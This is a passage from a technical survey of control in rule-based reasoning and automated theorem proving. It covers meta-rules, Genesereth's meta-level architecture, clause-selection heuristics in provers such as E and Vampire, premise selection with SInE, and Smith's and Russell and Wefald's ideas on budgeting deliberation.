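- If the index of leading economic indicators has been climbing for several months, rules with a coming recession among their conditions are probably not useful (0.7).
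- If the client is over 60, rules that mention low risk should very probably come before rules that mention high risk (0.8).

When the program needs to choose a stock, it goes through five steps:

1. It retrieves all the object-level rules that can recommend a stock.
2. It retrieves the meta-rules attached to the same question.
3. It runs the meta-rules, which may produce conclusions about the usefulness and order of the retrieved rules.
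4. It deletes any rule that is certain to be useless and sorts the rest.
5. It runs the remaining rules in their new order.

Suppose the client is 65, the index has not been climbing, and the program has retrieved these three rules:

| Rule | Recommendation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Bally | High risk, short term, gambling stocks |
| 42 | Wendy's | Food service, small company, short term |
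| 27 | Pacific Gas and Electric | Low risk, long term, coming recession |

The meta-rule about the index doesn't apply. To apply the one about age, the program examines the text of the rules. Rule 76 mentions high risk and Rule 27 mentions low risk, but Rule 42 mentions neither. The program therefore uses its ordinary investment rules to work out how risky Rule 42's recommendation is. Food service is sensitive to inflation because it depends on minimum-wage workers, and it also depends on foodstuffs, whose prices fluctuate. Both facts suggest high risk. The company's stable dividend suggests low risk, but in Davis's example the evidence for high risk is stronger. The program therefore moves Rule 27 ahead of the other two.

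The meta-rules identify the rules they affect by description rather than by name, so they also cover rules added later. In Planner, a programmer could list by name the procedures to try for a goal, but someone had to update the list whenever a useful new procedure was added.

Meta-rules can also conflict. If the client is over 60 and the index has been climbing, one meta-rule moves Rule 27 back and the other moves it ahead of Rule 76. Under Davis's sorting criteria, a rule goes earlier if an ordering requires it or if its usefulness is higher. Taken literally, these criteria put each of Rules 27 and 76 before the other, so the builder has to decide which criterion takes precedence. When two meta-rules specify opposite orderings, the program weighs their numerical strengths. Davis doubted that numbers could settle every such conflict.

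### Why usefulness differs from validity

To save work, a builder might add the advice about the index to Rule 27 itself, as a condition that the index has not been climbing. The program would then never use Rule 27 to recommend Pacific Gas and Electric while the index was climbing, even if a recession was coming. A climbing index makes a recession unlikely, but it doesn't make the recommendation wrong if one is coming.

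Davis therefore separates a rule's validity from its usefulness. The conditions of an object-level rule determine when its conclusion is justified, while a meta-rule estimates whether the rule is likely to be worth trying. For example, detecting a recession may take a lot of computation, so it makes sense to try other rules first when a recession is unlikely.

His medical example is a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. These can be symptoms of acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children. A doctor would consider appendicitis and other more likely causes first. If a builder made adulthood a condition of the porphyria rule, the program could never diagnose the disease in a child. A meta-rule can instead delay the porphyria rule until the program has considered the more likely causes, which keeps the diagnosis possible.

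The program can still make the diagnosis only if it eventually reaches the delayed rule. It may never do so if it stops at a time limit, and it deletes a rule altogether if a meta-rule concludes with certainty that the rule is useless. To keep rare conclusions reachable, a builder therefore has to write meta-rules that never declare a rule useless with certainty, and give the program enough time to try the rules at the end of the list.

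### Proving which step to take

Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, gives the meta level more control. Davis's meta-rules adjust a list that the engine has already retrieved, but in Genesereth's design the meta level chooses every step. The program repeats a short loop:

1. It updates its record of the current time.
2. It searches for a task that it can prove to be "recommended".
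3. It carries out that task.
4. It records that it has done so.

A task might be to apply a rule backward or to ask the user a question. The builder controls the program by writing axioms from which it can derive recommendations. Put in plainer notation, three of Genesereth's axioms are:

```
recommended(k) ← applicable(k), no applicable task is preferred to k
preferred(k1, k2) ← k1 reasons backward, k2 asks the user a question
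preferred(k1, k2) ← k1's subgoal is deeper than k2's subgoal
```

Together, the first two axioms make the program finish its backward reasoning before it asks the user for information. The last axiom produces depth-first search because it makes the program work first on the subgoals farthest from the original question. Swapping k1 and k2 in its conclusion produces breadth-first search. Another of Genesereth's axioms makes the program start with the subgoal that has the fewest solutions, much like the cheapest-first heuristic for ordering subgoals.

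A builder can start with an axiom that recommends every applicable task and add preferences one at a time. But preferences can block each other. Besides the axiom about the number of solutions, Genesereth has one for preferring more certain rules. If one task uses the more certain rule and another has fewer solutions, each is preferred to the other. If they are the only applicable tasks, neither is recommended and the program has nothing to do. The builder needs a further axiom to settle such cases.

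Genesereth and his colleagues built MRS, a system to support programs of this kind. It also let users specify which procedure the engine should use to store or derive a particular kind of statement. Van Harmelen objects that users had to write these procedures in the programming language Lisp. Users could change the procedures, but the program couldn't reason about them as it could about its axioms.

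### Choosing algebra methods in PRESS

PRESS, an equation-solving program from Edinburgh, shows how reasoning about methods can reduce search. Van Harmelen reports that it could solve problems from A-level mathematics exams, which 18-year-olds take in England and Wales.

The laws of algebra give an unguided engine too many choices. It can apply them to different parts of an equation and in both directions, so it might combine two logarithms and then split them again. PRESS instead looks at features of the equation, such as how many times the unknown occurs, and chooses a method that suits them. One of its axioms is that if x occurs exactly once, then isolating x gives a solution. Other methods try to reach that situation. For example, PRESS's methods can solve an equation with two logarithms like this:

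| Equation | Relevant feature | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ln(x + 1) + ln(x − 1) = 3 | x occurs twice, in separate logarithms | Bring the two occurrences closer together |
| ln((x + 1)(x − 1)) = 3 | The two occurrences can be merged | Multiply out |
| ln(x² − 1) = 3 | x occurs once | Undo the operations around x |
| x = √(e³ + 1), about 4.59 | x is alone | Stop |

(The negative square root is not a solution, because the original logarithms would have negative arguments.)

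PRESS proves at the meta level that an equation has a solution of a certain form, and it does the algebra in the course of the proof. Search is easier at the meta level because each step offers fewer choices and most wrong choices soon fail.

PRESS still chose among its methods by fixed control. It tried them in a set order, used the first that applied, and then started again from the top of the list. Another group later rewrote PRESS to reason about this choice as well. But adding levels can't remove fixed control entirely. Davis's program stops when it has no higher-level meta-rules to consult, and Genesereth's loop is an ordinary Lisp program.

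### Blackboard control

A blackboard system has a set of specialised modules and a shared store of partial results, called the blackboard. A module is ready to run when the blackboard holds results it can use, and several may be ready at once. Hearsay-II, an early blackboard system, chose among the ready modules with a single formula that combined several factors.

BB1, a blackboard system from the 1980s, had a separate blackboard for control, where the program recorded its general strategy, current focus and longer-term policies. Van Harmelen describes how a control heuristic on this blackboard could rate each possible action from 0 to 100. The heuristic also had a weight between 0 and 1, a recorded reason and a condition for when it should expire.

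Suppose the system adds up the weighted ratings. A heuristic with weight 0.8 rates action A at 90 and action B at 50, and another with weight 0.5 rates them at 20 and 100. Action A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 82, and action B scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 90, so B runs first. If the heuristic with weight 0.5 then expires, A scores 72 and B scores 40.

Recording a focus lets a program follow one plan over many steps. Davis admits that his meta-rules could not easily do this, because they affected only the current list of rules. BB1 could also learn a new strategy from its user. If the user overrode its choice of action, it started a dialogue to get the user's reason.

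### What explicit control costs

Davis had little evidence that programs needed meta-rules. He and his colleagues wrote about a dozen of them, and MYCIN was still small enough to run every relevant object-level rule. He called the mechanism something of "a solution looking for a problem". He also found no use for meta-rules about other meta-rules, though he had not looked hard for one. His argument that larger knowledge bases would need meta-rules is plausible, but he had no system large enough to test it. Cyc later grew far larger than MYCIN, but its builders relied heavily on special-purpose modules.

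Genesereth lists five programs built with MRS, including one that diagnosed faults in computer hardware, but gives no timings. He reports that explicit control made programs simpler to build and easier to modify. This is useful evidence from people who built such programs, but nobody had written the same programs another way for comparison. He also says that reasoning at the meta level can take at least as much work as the reasoning it directs, which is especially annoying when the advice saves no work.

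Van Harmelen measured this overhead by writing Prolog's usual search procedure as an explicit Prolog program, using it to reverse a list of 30 items, and comparing it with Prolog doing the same task directly. The search order was identical, so the difference in speed was all overhead. On three Prolog systems of the 1980s, the explicit version was between 24 and 52 times slower. With a 24-fold slowdown, control advice would have to eliminate about 96 per cent of the inference steps to match the speed of running Prolog directly.

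He then tried a version that used separate languages for the control rules and the object-level rules, a design he otherwise preferred. It was about 10,000 times slower than plain Prolog, and the gap grew with the length of the list. Much of the extra work came from handling variables explicitly instead of letting Prolog do it. He notes that building such basic operations into the system would reduce the overhead. The figures therefore reflect one way of implementing explicit control more than what a current engine would need.

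Good control advice can sometimes save more computation than it adds. Van Harmelen reports that Owen wrote a special search procedure for rules about protein structure. The procedure stored intermediate results for later use and ran twice as fast as plain Prolog, although its basic machinery had an overhead similar to the one van Harmelen had measured for the simpler design.

Genesereth proposed reducing the overhead by compiling the control axioms. If the axioms completely determine the order of the steps, a compiler could turn them into an ordinary program that does no reasoning about control. If some choices depend on the case, the program could consult the meta level only for those. Genesereth did not yet have a compiler that could handle every set of control axioms. In the hardware diagnosis program, the builders did part of the compiling by hand.

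Van Harmelen examined partial evaluation, the main technique for such compiling. It carries out in advance every step that doesn't depend on the question. But the compiled program becomes outdated when the rules change, too little may be known in advance to save much work, and the resulting code can be enormous. He concluded in 1989 that overhead was still "the major obstruction" to using this kind of control in practice.

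### The case for procedures

If a builder already knows the right sequence of steps, a procedure is often the best way to express it. Georgeff argues that many problems have solutions of this kind, and that forcing these solutions into independent rules makes them harder to understand.

Georgeff's example is a set of seven rules that rewrite strings of letters. One turns S into ABC. Three add letters, by turning A into aA, B into bB, and C into cC. The other three finish the string by turning A into a, B into b, and C into c. If the engine can apply the rules in any order, it can produce strings such as abbccc, with any number of each letter. Georgeff then specifies a sequence in which the engine uses the rule for S, goes through the three adding rules in order as many times as desired, and then uses the three finishing rules. Every string produced this way has equal numbers of a's, b's and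 c's, such as aabbcc.

In some problems, an answer is correct only if the steps are done in a particular order. Builders of production systems often enforced such an order by having each rule add a marker to working memory that triggered the next rule. Georgeff points out that the triggered rule then needs a higher priority than all the other matching rules, and that the builder must check that the marker doesn't trigger any other rule. He recommends writing the sequence separately from the rules, so that people can inspect and change it without editing them.

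Control rules written as logical axioms can still be procedural. Van Harmelen's system, Socrates, used logic for its control rules, but he found that most of his example axioms made sense only as ordered lists of steps. Genesereth gives a three-line Lisp procedure for building a tower of blocks. His logical version must state the steps, their inputs and their order, and it needs several more axioms before the engine can run it. He accepts the extra length because the logical form can also describe a program whose steps are only partly decided.

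A suitable programming language can also protect against unsound control. In Socrates, a careless user could write a control axiom that proved "A and B" by proving only A. LCF, an early proof program, let users write search strategies as procedures in the language ML. ML's type system allowed a strategy to produce theorems only by applying the permitted inference rules, so a bad strategy could fail or run forever, but it couldn't prove something false. Users of current proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle also write proof strategies as programs, and a small trusted part of the system checks the resulting steps.

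Explicit rules have the advantage when the best next step depends on the case and people often change the knowledge base. They can also help a program explain its strategy to a user, which was one purpose of NEOMYCIN, a redesigned version of MYCIN. Davis recommends meta-rules only if many object-level rules often apply at once and nobody can fix the right order in which to apply them in advance. For a small, stable set of rules, he expects the overhead to outweigh the benefit.

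### What rule engines offer now

In 2026, rule engines still rely heavily on priorities and conflict resolution. CLIPS, a production-system language that NASA developed in the 1980s, lets programmers give each rule a priority between −10,000 and 10,000. It chooses among rules of equal priority using one of seven strategies, several of which use recency or the number of tests in a rule's conditions.

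Drools, a widely used engine for business rules, also has priorities and can calculate them from the current facts. A builder can also put rules into groups and activate one group at a time, or let only one rule in a group run. Groups express more directly that all of A should come before all of B, so they can prevent the error that Davis described. Drools also lets a program veto a rule just before it runs. Davis criticised a similar filter in Planner because it judged candidates one at a time and couldn't compare them.

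Neither engine has a standard equivalent of Davis's advice about "rules that mention a recession". Builders can store a fact such as "the current stage is diagnosis" in working memory and have the rules test it, but that again mixes control with subject matter, which Georgeff wanted to avoid.

Small declarative instructions, such as tabling declarations, magic-set settings and triggers, have been more successful than a full meta level. The builder states each instruction separately from the fact or rule it applies to, and fast built-in code carries it out without first proving that it should.

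Clingo, a solver that searches for sets of conclusions consistent with a program's rules, comes closer to Genesereth's preferences. A builder can write conditional statements about which undecided facts to consider first and whether to try them as true or false. This advice affects which solution the solver finds first and how long it takes, but not which solutions exist. A builder can therefore test the advice by finding all the solutions with and without it and comparing the running times.

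## Choosing the next clause in a theorem prover

A theorem prover can derive millions of statements from a few dozen, too many for anyone to write advice about each one. Its main control decision is which statement to work on next, and it usually chooses by calculating a score for each.

### Proof by contradiction and resolution

Most provers for first-order logic work by contradiction. To prove that Larry is Rob's sibling, the prover adds "Larry is not Rob's sibling" to a consistent knowledge base and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the added statement must be false, so Larry is Rob's sibling.

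The prover first turns every statement into clauses. A clause lists alternatives, at least one of which holds. For example, "if P(x) then P(f(x))" becomes "not P(x), or P(f(x))".

Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other its denial. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it derives "B or C", because C must hold if A is true and B must hold if A is false. When clauses contain variables, the prover substitutes terms for them to make the two parts match. For example, it substitutes a for x to derive P(f(a)) from P(a) and the rule above.

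Combining "A" with "not A" leaves a clause with no alternatives. This empty clause can't be true, so it is the contradiction the prover searches for. Current provers such as E and Vampire use superposition, which extends resolution to handle equations efficiently.

### The given-clause algorithm

These provers organise the search with the given-clause algorithm, which keeps a set of waiting clauses and a set of processed ones. At the start, every clause is waiting. The prover then repeats a loop:

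1. It picks a waiting clause, called the given clause.
2. It simplifies this clause using the processed clauses, and discards it if they make it redundant.
3. If the result is the empty clause, it stops and reports a proof.
4. Otherwise, it moves the clause to the processed set, combines it with the clauses there, and adds the results to the waiting set.

The prover has always made every permitted combination of the processed clauses, so it never has to combine them with one another again. The loop continues until the prover finds a contradiction, reaches a resource limit, or can derive nothing new (*BliStrTune*, 2016). In the last case the processed set is saturated, and if the prover is complete, the statement it was trying to prove does not follow from the axioms.

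Suppose the prover starts with four clauses, in this order: Q(a); not Q(a); if P(x) then P(f(x)); and P(a). If it always picks the oldest waiting clause, the search goes like this:

| Pick | Given clause | New clause | Waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q(a) | None | not Q(a); the rule; P(a) |
| 2 | not Q(a) | Empty clause | The rule; P(a); empty clause |
| 3 | The rule | None | P(a); empty clause |
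| 4 | P(a) | P(f(a)) | Empty clause; P(f(a)) |
| 5 | Empty clause | The prover stops | P(f(a)) |

(The trace assumes that the prover uses the rule only on facts that satisfy its condition. It could also combine the rule with itself, but it doesn't need to.)

If the prover always picks the newest clause, it picks P(a) and then the rule, which together give P(f(a)). That is now the newest clause, and it leads to P(f(f(a))), then P(f(f(f(a)))), and so on forever. The prover never picks Q(a) or its denial, although they contradict each other and were there from the start.

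Picking the clause with the fewest symbols works best here. Q(a), its denial and P(a) have two symbols each, not counting "not", and the rule has five. If the prover breaks ties by age, it picks Q(a) and then its denial. Together they yield the empty clause, which has no symbols, so the prover picks it next and stops.

### Size, age and fairness

According to *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), size and age were still the two most common measures for picking clauses. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) explains that small clauses are preferred because small conclusions typically come from small premises, and the empty clause is the smallest. Small clauses also tend to be more general, so they apply in more cases. Picking by age amounts to breadth-first search, which eventually reaches every clause but spends a lot of time on large,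 useless ones.

Most provers therefore keep one queue of clauses sorted by size and another sorted by age, and take clauses from them in a fixed ratio. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the prover picks the smallest clause ten times, then the oldest clause once, and repeats.

The occasional pick by age guarantees fairness. Schulz (2026), in *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, describes selection as fair if it never delays a non-redundant clause forever. Completeness depends on fairness, because the clause that the prover keeps passing over may be the one it needs. In the four-clause example, newest-first selection is unfair and misses the contradiction, even though resolution is complete. With a 10-to-1 ratio, a clause with 1,000 older clauses ahead of it waits for at most 1,001 picks by age, or about 11,000 picks in total, which may still take longer than the user will wait.

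Picking by size alone can also be fair. Suppose a ten-symbol clause is waiting while the prover derives P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on. Each new clause is one symbol longer than the last, so the prover picks the waiting clause before the chain reaches eleven symbols. In general, a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many clauses below any given size, apart from changes in the names of variables, and the prover can delete duplicates. But if the builder gives f a weight of zero, perhaps to favour clauses that contain it, every clause in the chain has the same weight as P(a), and the prover never picks the ten-symbol clause.

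### Deleting redundant clauses

A prover can throw away many clauses without losing any proofs. If it has already processed "everything has P", the clause "P(a) or Q(b)" adds nothing, because the general clause already implies it. The general clause subsumes the longer one. The prover can use the general clause to reach any contradiction it could have reached from the longer one, usually in fewer steps.

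Equations also let the prover simplify clauses. Given x + 0 = x, it can replace P((a + 0) + 0) with P(a). To keep such replacements from repeating forever, the prover orders terms and only replaces a term with a smaller one. Neither side of an equation such as x + y = y + x is larger in general, so the prover can't always replace one side with the other.

The ordering can also limit which combinations the prover tries. In the rule "not P(x), or P(f(x))", the part P(f(x)) is larger than P(x). If the prover works only on the largest part of each clause, it can combine this rule only with a clause whose largest part is a denial of P. The example contains no such clause, so P(a) no longer combines with the rule, and the endless chain never starts, even if the prover picks the newest clause first. Superposition stays complete under this restriction, which is one reason it performs so much better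 than plain resolution.

This checking takes time, and provers differ in how much of it they do. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) distinguishes two main versions of the given-clause algorithm, named after the provers Otter and DISCOUNT. Otter's version also uses waiting clauses to simplify other clauses, so it can find redundancies sooner. DISCOUNT's version does nothing with a waiting clause until it picks it, which makes each round faster when millions of clauses are waiting.

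The same work criticises the algorithm for being too coarse. Once the prover picks a clause, it must combine that clause with every suitable processed clause, even if only one combination is useful. The other combinations fill the waiting set with unneeded clauses.

### What a comparison of heuristics found in 2016

By the 2010s, prover developers had many rules of thumb for picking clauses, but nobody had published a systematic test of them. Schulz and Möhrmann tested 14 heuristics in the prover E in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* (2016). They used 13,774 problems from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), the standard library for such tests, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

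| How E picked clauses | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | 4,930 |
| Fewest symbols first | 5,340 |
| 2 by size, then 1 by age | 7,220 |
| 5 by size, then 1 by age | 7,331 |
| 10 by size, then 1 by age | 7,385 |
| 15 by size, then 1 by age | 7,287 |
| 10 to 1, after processing all the original clauses | 7,467 |
| An evolved mixture of five measures | 8,423 |

Choosing clauses by size alone did only slightly better than choosing by age alone, but the mixture did much better than either. Between them, oldest-first and fewest-symbols-first solved 6,329 problems, over a thousand fewer than the 10-to-1 mixture, although together they had twice as much time. A likely reason is that many proofs need a few large clauses, which choosing by size alone would postpone too long, and many small ones, which choosing by age alone would reach too late.

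The exact ratio made little difference overall, but it mattered for problems consisting only of single equations. A 15-to-1 mixture solved 70 per cent of these and a 2-to-1 mixture solved 60 per cent, while fewest-symbols-first alone solved 63 per cent and oldest-first alone solved 32 per cent. The tests did not support another rule of thumb, that a prover should prefer equations it can use in one direction.

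After 300 seconds, E typically had about 30 million clauses waiting. Schulz and Möhrmann also found that only a small share of the clauses E picked ended up in the proof, even for fairly easy problems that all the heuristics they compared on this measure could solve. *ProofWatch* (2018) likewise calls the existing heuristics "quite bad", because most of the clauses they pick are useless for the proof.

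These counts are for an old version of E, but Schulz still used the 10-to-1 mixture as the baseline for his experiments in 2026. Researchers have also trained neural networks to pick clauses, with large gains on some collections of problems.

### Keeping the search close to the question

Selecting clauses by size or age ignores what the user asked. If the knowledge base is consistent, any contradiction must depend on the denial of the statement the prover is trying to prove, so it makes sense to concentrate on clauses connected with that denial.

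Set of support, a restriction from the 1960s, requires every inference to use the denied question or a clause derived from it. A prover can enforce this by starting with only the question's clauses in the waiting set and all other clauses in the processed set. If "not Q(a)" is the denied question in the four-clause example, the prover picks it, combines it with Q(a), and finds the contradiction. It never combines P(a) with the rule, because neither comes from the denied question.

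With plain resolution and a consistent knowledge base, set of support preserves completeness. Schulz points out, however, that it is incompatible with the ordering-based methods that make modern provers fast. A small example shows how the two can clash:

- The knowledge base says that Bill or George is Sue's parent.
- It also says that Bill is not Sue's parent.
- The denied question is that George is not Sue's parent.

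Suppose the ordering lets the prover work only on the "Bill" part of the either-or statement. The prover could then combine that statement with the denial about Bill to derive that George is the parent, but set of support forbids this because both clauses come from the knowledge base. Set of support would allow the prover to combine the either-or statement with the denied question, but the ordering forbids that because the step uses the "George" part. With no permitted steps left, the prover stops without finding a contradiction, even though the answer follows in two steps.

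A milder approach is to keep every clause but give better scores to those that resemble the question. *Extending E Prover with Similarity Based Clause Selection Strategies* (2016) describes one of E's older scoring methods, which gives less weight to symbols that occur in the question. A clause that shares those symbols counts as smaller, so the prover picks it earlier. In the 2016 comparison, a goal-directed score on its own did no better than ordinary symbol counting. When the prover used that score for five picks in six and age for the sixth, it solved 7,379 problems, about as many as with the 10-to-1 mixture of size and age.

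Twee, a prover for equations, goes further and replaces whole expressions from the question with single symbols, which makes the clauses containing them shorter. Schulz extended this idea to full first-order logic in the prover E. In his example, the question contains f(f(a, b), b), which has five symbols. The prover adds the definitions f(a, b) = c₁ and f(c₁, b) = c₂. It can then rewrite the six-symbol clause P(f(f(a, b), b)) as P(c₂), which has two symbols. A six-symbol clause with no expressions from the question keeps its full size, so the prover selects it later.

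The definitions add new symbols and clauses to the search, so Schulz also tried getting the same effect through scoring alone. E marks every variable-free expression that occurs in the question. If a marked expression normally has weight w, the new score gives it

c + m × w,

where the user chooses c and m. Setting m to 0 and c to 1 makes every marked expression count as a single symbol, as it would after the rewriting. The question contains only finitely many such expressions, so selection stays fair as long as neither number is negative.

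He tested these methods on 19,351 problems, with 60 seconds of processor time for each problem. Each method picked ten clauses by score for every one it picked by age.

| Method | Proofs found | Saturated without a contradiction | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary symbol counting | 7,627 | 973 | 8,600 |
| Definitions for the largest expressions only | 7,744 | 972 | 8,716 |
| New score, no definitions | 8,038 | 972 | 9,010 |
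| Definitions for all expressions | 8,404 | 982 | 9,386 |

With every expression defined, E solved 9 per cent more problems than with ordinary symbol counting, a large gain for such a simple change. The new score produced about half that gain. Schulz suspects that the definitions do more than change which clauses E picks, because in some problems combining them with other clauses produced useful special cases. The new score is more practical in one respect, because the builder can mix it with other scores, whereas the definitions change the problem itself.

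The methods also solved different problems. Together, the four solved 9,804, and adding four variants that simplified or processed the original clauses early brought the total to 10,216. Fifteen of these were problems that no earlier prover in TPTP's records had solved. However, the baseline was a single setting of E, and a prover that already tries many settings on each problem may gain less.

### Discarding premises before the search

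When the knowledge base is very large, the prover may run out of time before it has processed the original clauses. According to Vampire's *Our Trophies*, some competition problems contain about 3.5 million axioms. Premise selection picks out the statements that look relevant and gives only those to the prover.

SInE, a well-known method for selecting relevant statements, counts how many statements each symbol occurs in. It starts with the symbols in the question and selects every statement whose rarest symbol is one of them. It repeats this with the symbols in the selected statements until it finds no new statements or reaches a set number of rounds.

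Suppose "grandparent" occurs in 3 statements, "parent" in 50, "birthday" in 200 and "person" in 10,000. A question about grandparents selects the definition of "grandparent", which contains "parent". "Parent" then selects the statement that every parent is a person. But "person" does not select "every person has a birthday", because "birthday" is rarer. Without this restriction, a common word like "person" would bring in thousands of irrelevant statements.

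The restriction can also exclude statements that the proof needs. Suppose the question is whether it follows that no robot is a person, and the knowledge base says that every person is mortal and no robot is mortal. If "mortal" occurs in fewer statements than "robot" or "person", it is the rarest symbol in both of the statements needed. SInE then selects neither, because the question doesn't mention "mortal".

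A tolerance setting can fix this. With a tolerance of 4, a symbol can select a statement if the symbol is at most four times as common as the rarest symbol in that statement. "Robot" then selects the statement about robots, which introduces "mortal", and "mortal" selects the statement about people. A higher tolerance loses fewer proofs but leaves the prover with more to search.

In TPTP's results for the competition's large-theory division in 2008, two versions of SInE solved 88 and 86 of 150 problems, while the entries based on Vampire and E solved 76 and 34. The entries also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure premise selection alone. Other developers soon adopted the idea. According to TPTP's system descriptions, by 2013 E's competition entry used a similar analysis to make several smaller sets of axioms before starting the search.

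*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) distinguishes two versions of problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics. "Bushy" problems include only the earlier results that the human proof needed, while "chainy" problems include everything that came before. The chainy versions are typically much harder for a prover, even though they contain every premise in the bushy versions.

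### Which choices sacrifice completeness

Like other changes of control, these choices can't make a sound prover unsound, but some of them can make it miss a proof however long it runs:

| Choice | Does the prover stay complete? |
|---|---|
| Mixing size and age | Yes |
| Always picking the newest clause | No |
| Deleting subsumed clauses and simplifying with equations | Yes, if it follows the ordering rules |
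| Giving better scores to clauses like the question | Yes, if selection stays fair |
| Set of support | Yes with plain resolution and a consistent knowledge base, but not in general with superposition |
| Working on whichever part of a clause has the fewest partners | Not in general |
| Discarding very large clauses | No |
| Selecting premises with SInE | No |

Builders sometimes give up completeness on purpose. *Selecting the selection* (2016) proposes estimating how many new clauses each part of the given clause would produce, then choosing the part with the lowest estimate. It also argues for allowing choices that break the completeness conditions, because a smaller search may find more proofs in the time available. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) mentions discarding exceptionally large clauses to keep the waiting set manageable. Vampire's Limited Resource Strategy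 discards clauses the prover is unlikely to reach before time runs out.

The loss of completeness matters most when the prover runs out of clauses to process without finding a proof. The restrictions on the search may have excluded a proof, so the prover can't conclude that the statement does not follow.

### Results of the CASC competition

Developers compare complete systems each year at the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC). Its organiser, Sutcliffe (2026), records in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* that 23 systems took part in Lisbon on 27 July 2026. The ranking in each division depends on how many problems a system solves with an acceptable proof or, for statements that don't follow, an acceptable counterexample. The organisers shuffle the statements in each problem, so a prover that picks clauses by age can't benefit from a helpful original order.

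CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) reports that Vampire won all eight divisions held that year, the first system to do so. TU Wien Informatics, one of the institutions that develop Vampire, reports in *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) that the prover won every division again the following year.

In TPTP's scores for 2025, Vampire's lead varied a lot between divisions. In the main division for first-order theorems, Vampire solved 455 of 500 problems and E, in second place, solved 364. iProver solved 367 but produced proofs for only 278, so it ranked below E. For problems consisting only of single equations, Vampire solved 263 of 300 and Twee solved 258, including seven that no other entrant solved. The previous year's version of Vampire, run for comparison, solved 466 of the first-order problems, 11 more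 than the new one.

These scores can't show which way of picking clauses is best, because the entrants also differ in their inference rules, preprocessing and use of multiple processor cores. The winner, Vampire, also uses more than one method. In a log from the 2026 competition, published by TPTP (2026), it has 180 seconds and seven cores for a problem, and one of the settings it tries uses set of support. Trying an incomplete setting is reasonable here because Vampire can try others if it fails.

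## Dividing a limited budget of time and memory

Vampire can try a setting that may fail because it has time left for others. That time is limited, and deciding what to do uses the same budget as making inferences. A builder therefore has to ask whether control is worth the resources it uses before dividing up the rest.

### When control is worth its cost

Smith compares inference engines by plotting the average work on a problem against the depth of search it needs. Control slows the exponential growth of this work, but deciding which inferences to make adds work too.

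The table below uses made-up figures to show the shape of his curves, and counts only the paths at the deepest level. An uncontrolled engine has four choices at each level. Control worked out by the builder at compile time reduces these to three, but adds 5 units of work to each problem as its share of the builder's work. Run-time control reduces the choices to two, but each step takes 11 units of work, 10 of them for deciding.

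| Depth of search | No control | Compile-time control | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| 4 | 256 | 86 | 176 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,054 | 11,264 |

The engine performs best without control on the easiest problem. Run-time control begins to save work between depths 3 and 4, and at depth 10 it saves about 99 per cent of the work.

Perfect control would leave only the right step at each level, so the inference work would grow linearly with the number of levels. But finding those steps takes more work than searching everything without any control, as in the last of Smith's three absurd designs.

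The control needed for hard problems takes too much computation to use on easy ones. For example, an engine can't try to prove for every subgoal that the search will never succeed, but without such a proof it may run forever.

Ideally, the engine would identify hard problems before starting. Assessing difficulty accurately usually takes too much work, but the engine can sometimes use signs that are easy to check. A rule that doesn't belong to any ring of rules can't cause a loop, so the engine can skip loop control for it. In the operating-system example, a builder could mark every request that searches for files as potentially hard. When no such sign is available, the engine has to start without an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

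### Alternating control and problem solving

In Smith's simplest policy for this situation, the engine alternates between spending one unit of time on the problem and one unit looking for a better way to solve it. If it finds a better way, it switches to it.

If ordinary problem solving needs n turns, the n − 1 control turns between them bring the total to 2n − 1, which is less than twice the minimum of n.

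Now suppose that control needs n turns to find a good strategy, which then solves the problem in m turns. While control takes its n turns, problem solving also takes n, and in the worst case these are all wasted, so the total is 2n + m. An engine that ran control first would need n + m. Since 2n + m is less than 2(n + m), alternating again takes less than twice as many turns. If n is 100 and m is 20, for example, the engine takes 220 turns instead of 120.

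This guarantee doesn't depend on any estimate of difficulty. It leaves out the work of switching, so the turns mustn't be too short. The engine must also be able to stop, change its plan and keep its results. If it has been solving subgoals in the order A, B, C, D and the recommended order changes to A, C, D, B, it should keep its answers to A. An ordinary depth-first engine may not manage this, because it keeps its unfinished work in a form that other parts of the program can't easily rearrange.

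The turns can be unequal. With ten units of problem solving for each unit of control, an easy problem takes at most about 10 per cent longer than it needs to. A hard problem can take 11n + m turns instead of n + m, which approaches eleven times the minimum when m is small. This split makes sense if hard problems are rare.

A builder can also start with an uneven split and even it out. Smith suggests 9 units of problem solving and 1 of control, then 8 and 2, then 7 and 3, down to equal shares. Easy problems lose very little this way. By the time the shares are equal, problem solving has had 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 units more than control, which hardly matters on a hard problem. (Smith gives a looser figure of 36.)

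In an extreme version, the engine works without control until it has done a fixed amount of work, and only then starts to deliberate. With a threshold of 200 units and the figures in the table, a problem of depth 3 takes 64 units, and one of depth 10 takes 200 + 11,264 = 11,464. But a problem of depth 4 takes 200 + 176 = 376, more than either method alone, because the engine switched methods when it was 56 units from finishing. The threshold measures only the work already done, which may be a poor indicator of how much remains.

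An inference engine can use several thresholds to introduce stronger control gradually. For ordering subgoals, Smith suggests starting with the order in which they arise, then switching to the cheapest-first heuristic, and searching for the best order only if that fails too. The engine can measure its progress by processor time, inference steps, or the number of open branches in the search. Smith finds the last measure promising because it allows the engine to continue as long as it has few alternatives to consider.

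### What a computation is worth

Taking turns treats all deliberation alike, whereas Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, proposed a way to decide whether a particular piece of reasoning is worth doing. Their theory is part of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

A program has to choose an action, and α is the one that currently looks best. It could act now, or first carry out a computation c, after which another action, α_c, may look best. The value of the computation is

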